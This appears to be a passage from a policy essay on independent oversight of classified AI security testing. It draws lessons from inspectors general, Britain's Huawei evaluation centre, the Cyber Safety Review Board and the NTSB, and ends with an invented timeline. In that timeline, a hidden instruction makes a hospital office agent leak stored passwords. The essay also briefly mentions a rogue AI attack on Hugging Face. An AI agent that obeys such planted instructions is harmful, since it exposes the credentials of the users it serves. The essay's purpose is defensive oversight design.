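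An inspector general works inside the government and can find things that a committee can't. In 2014 the CIA's director denied that the agency had hacked into computers used by Senate staff who were investigating its treatment of prisoners. The CIA's inspector general then found that five employees had improperly accessed the Senate's files. But inspectors general are easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The NSA and the Commerce Department have separate inspectors general, and neither can inspect an AI company the way they would inspect their own agency.

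Courts can force an agency to act only if someone brings a case, and people can't challenge a secret decision they don't know about. A judge who hears from only one side can also miss a lot. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Britain and the United States sometimes let a lawyer with a security clearance argue against the government in secret hearings, which helps if the lawyer knows enough to spot what is missing.

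In 2015, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled that GCHQ's arrangements for receiving communications intercepted by the NSA had been unlawful because the public did not know the safeguards. The arrangements became lawful once the government disclosed a summary of its rules during the case. The tribunal did not require GCHQ to reveal whose messages it had read. In the American lawsuit over the White House framework, a judge could similarly read all 60 withheld pages in private and order the release of only the procedures.

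These bodies are best at checking whether officials followed the rules. Few judges or congressional staff could tell whether a team had done a good job of attacking an AI agent, so someone with technical skill also has to review the work.

### The Huawei centre

For more than a decade, Britain ran a technical investigation of products made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment company, mostly at Huawei's expense. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Officials were worried about security risks from Huawei equipment in the country's phone and broadband networks. The centre's staff examined the equipment and its source code in secure offices, and needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services.

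In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government reviewed the centre and set up an oversight board early the next year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments and from customers such as BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if its members disagreed.

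Huawei owned the centre but could not easily direct its work. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the National Cyber Security Centre chose which products to examine. Every year, the government paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. The auditors did not judge the technical work, which the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed separately.

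The board reported to the National Security Adviser every year and published its findings. In 2017 it concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, according to *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). Two years later it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them (Skadden, 2019). The 2020 report disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment in use, according to Converge Digest. By then the board could give only limited assurance that anyone was managing the long-term risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

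The 2021 report was also critical, yet all the board's members, including Huawei's, agreed to it. They could have put sensitive details in a confidential annex but decided they didn't need one. This is fairly strong evidence that a company can pay for an investigation, sit on the board that oversees it, and still face a frank public report.

But the board had less success in getting Huawei to change. In 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability the centre reported, but the centre still saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, a problem the auditors had raised in earlier years. The board could advise ministers and embarrass the company, but it couldn't fine Huawei or ban its products. Ministers decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. The immediate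 cause was new American sanctions, which the National Cyber Security Centre feared would leave it unable to vouch for some products.

The centre's staff had to make sure that the source code they read was the code running in the equipment on sale. During 2020, Huawei showed that the two matched for eight versions of its products. AISI faced a similar difficulty with the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

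A similar centre for AI models would need to handle the equities problem better. GCHQ, which had the final say on the board, also spies on foreign networks, many of which used Huawei equipment. BT and Vodafone had good reason to want flaws fixed, but they could not object to a flaw being kept secret if they did not know about it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried something different with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious incidents after they happened. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with members from government and industry. Its first report covered the flaw in Apache's software that got Alibaba into trouble with the Chinese ministry. The second covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large organisations by simple methods, according to Lawfare.

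The third was the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers working for the Chinese state had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US ambassador to China. Fortune (2024) reported that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

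The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the digital key they used. Microsoft published the explanation in September 2023 and told the board in November that it was inaccurate, but left customers to rely on it until March 2024, when it corrected the post after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The board had no power to demand documents or punish anyone, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation and on publicity. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates. SecurityWeek credits the report with triggering major changes at the company. Microsoft might have been less open if it had expected such harsh conclusions. Some of the board's members worked for Microsoft's competitors, which is a reasonable objection to the board's makeup.

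On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the new administration ended the memberships of all advisory committees that reported to the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), according to SecureWorld (2025). The board was investigating Salt Typhoon's attacks on American telecoms networks. Three months later, a former member, Jamil Jaffer, said that no government body was looking into the campaign adequately (Livesay, 2025, *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign*). The administration could have chosen its own advisers without abandoning the investigation. The board existed under an executive order, so the president could end its work without a vote in Congress.

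### Air accident investigation

The board's designers modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. But the NTSB has a much stronger position. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in a 1974 law. It has five members, no more than three from any one political party, and it can subpoena documents.

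Air accident investigators need the manufacturer's help because its engineers know the aircraft best. Under an international agreement, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the plane was designed and built can send representatives, who bring the manufacturers' engineers as advisers.

When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates an air accident, it makes the manufacturer, the airline and others, such as the pilots' union, "parties" to the inquiry. The parties' specialists examine the wreckage and check facts in groups led by NTSB investigators. The parties can't bring lawyers or insurers. After the fact-finding, they may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause, usually in a public meeting.

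A company that breaks the rules of an investigation can lose its privileges. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and Boeing became a party to the investigation. In June the company gave reporters details that the NTSB had not released, along with its own view of the cause. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were collecting.

The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, with facts but no conclusions. It may take a year or more to finish the investigation. It keeps some material private, such as cockpit sound recordings, but can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. It can't order anyone to change an aircraft, although the Transportation Department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. American law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a manufacturer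 has less reason to hide its mistakes from investigators.

The method can be too slow. Indonesian investigators were still studying the October 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX when a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. An investigator who finds a serious flaw in an AI model therefore has to warn people long before explaining what caused it.

An investigator of secret tests would mainly have difficulty knowing when to begin. A plane crash is public, but if testers at a classified facility find a flaw in a model and say nothing, nobody else knows there is something to investigate. An AI version of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, would need a rule that testers log every serious flaw in a record that someone outside their agency can see.

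### Outsiders who see what the public can't

Some outside evaluators already read material that AI companies withhold from the public. METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from that internal report and that their review was fairly lightweight. Readers couldn't check the internal report, but they learned how much evidence supported the evaluators' conclusions.

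Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's restraint. The terms improved that month, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessors, though customer data and the model's architecture remained off limits. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks and incidents and kept only a right to make narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish.

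For METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A government tester could make the same kind of statement about classified information, so that readers learn how much the omission matters without seeing what was withheld.

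Outside evaluators can also work quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its servers on 16 July 2026 and published a technical account on 29 July, and by 26 August OpenAI had published its report and METR and Redwood Research had published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If a company and its outside evaluators can explain such a complicated incident in about six weeks, a government tester should seldom need a year to publish the basic facts about a flaw.

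OpenAI kept some control over that investigation by choosing the period the researchers could examine and retaining the right to redact anything not already public, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They stood by their conclusions but admitted that they made some drafting decisions partly because they worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. METR has argued that independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,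 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

These evaluators see the company's secrets but not the government's. Cleared independent assessors, such as the research centres the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could see both. They could check whether the NSA's test was sound, whether the agency told the company what it found, and whether the company's repair worked. Ernst & Young's audits of the Huawei centre show that a private firm can supply cleared staff for this kind of work.

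A government can also remove an assessor by revoking their security clearance. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, and ordered the suspension of clearances at the security company where he worked. Krebs had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A law that establishes an assessor should therefore require the government to give Congress written reasons before it revokes the assessor's clearance, and to let a replacement finish the work.

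### Delayed and summary publication

Some of what an assessor learns can reach the public later, or in a shorter form. The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's treatment of prisoners ran to about 6,700 pages, nearly all still classified. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages, after arguing with the White House and the CIA for eight months about what to black out. The summary gave the public a detailed account that the CIA disputed and would not itself have written.

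A summary of a flaw in an AI model could fit on one page. It could include the product's name, what an attacker could have done, when the testers told the company, how long customers were exposed, and how well the repair worked in a second test. It would leave out the wording of the attack and any intelligence behind it. The assessor should write it, since an agency or company summarising its own work could leave out the most embarrassing part.

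The company and the agency should set the publication date in advance, perhaps 90 days after the company learns of the flaw, and keep to it even if the repair is incomplete. An assessor could allow one short extension if publishing on time would clearly help attackers more than users, and report the extension in the summary.

Some flaws may have to stay out of individual summaries for years. An annual count would at least show how many flaws there were, how many the companies had repaired, and how many the government had decided to keep secret. ODNI's figures on software flaws leave out that last number, which would best help the public judge how far the government favours disclosure.

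### An invented case

Suppose Congress has combined these checks in one law, and a company called Larch submits its newest office agent for a classified test. Hospitals already use an earlier version. The NSA runs the test with a CAISI tester present, and tries a method it knows only from spying on a foreign hacking group.

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A hidden instruction makes the agent send out the user's stored passwords in 60% of attempts, and the hospital version has the same flaw. The testers enter it in a register that they can't alter afterwards. | The NSA and CAISI; the NSA's inspector general and the assessor, who receive every entry |
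| 2 | The NSA asks to keep the flaw secret, because a foreign ministry uses Larch's agent. | The departments on the equities board; cleared staff of the intelligence committees |
| 8 | The board votes to disclose the flaw. | Two cleared engineers at Larch, who read the full account; their colleagues, who get a version without the source |
| 10 | Larch changes both versions to block most of the attacks. | Hospitals, which hear that there was a serious flaw and that they should change their passwords |
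| 24 | The testers attack again and succeed in 3% of attempts. | Larch and the assessor |
| 60 | The assessor finishes its report, to which Larch and the NSA may add objections. | Larch, which gets a version without the source; the agencies and the committees, which get all of it |
| 98 | The assessor publishes a summary, 90 days after Larch heard of the flaw. | The public |

Larch wants the summary to describe the flaw as fixed. The testers object that an attacker who can try 25 times would still have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The assessor publishes the 3% figure and both opinions. A hospital can then decide to keep passwords where the agent can't reach them, without waiting for Larch to reduce the attack's success rate further.

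The summary also says that the assessor left out how the testers knew of the method, and that the omission doesn't affect its conclusions about Larch. The foreign hackers may still guess that someone has been watching them, especially if they have used the method only a few times. If the NSA thinks this likely, it can ask the assessor to describe the attack more vaguely, but it can't ask for the flaw to be removed from the register.

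The NSA's testers might never enter the flaw in the register. To keep it hidden, the CAISI tester would have to stay quiet too, and the inspector general could still find the attack by comparing the register with the facility's computer logs. The design is weakest here, because a president could dismiss the inspector general and order CAISI to stay away. The committees might notice that the entries had stopped, but they would have trouble proving that anyone had found a flaw.

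The board might also have voted on day 8 to keep the flaw secret. Larch and the hospitals would then not be told about it, and the assessor couldn't publish a summary. The committees would receive the board's reasons, and the board would have to vote again after 90 days, or within a day if the NSA saw anyone else using the flaw. If criminals stole a hospital's passwords in the meantime, the committees could use the register to find out how long the government had known about the flaw. The public would see only that the number of flaws kept secret that year had gone up by one.
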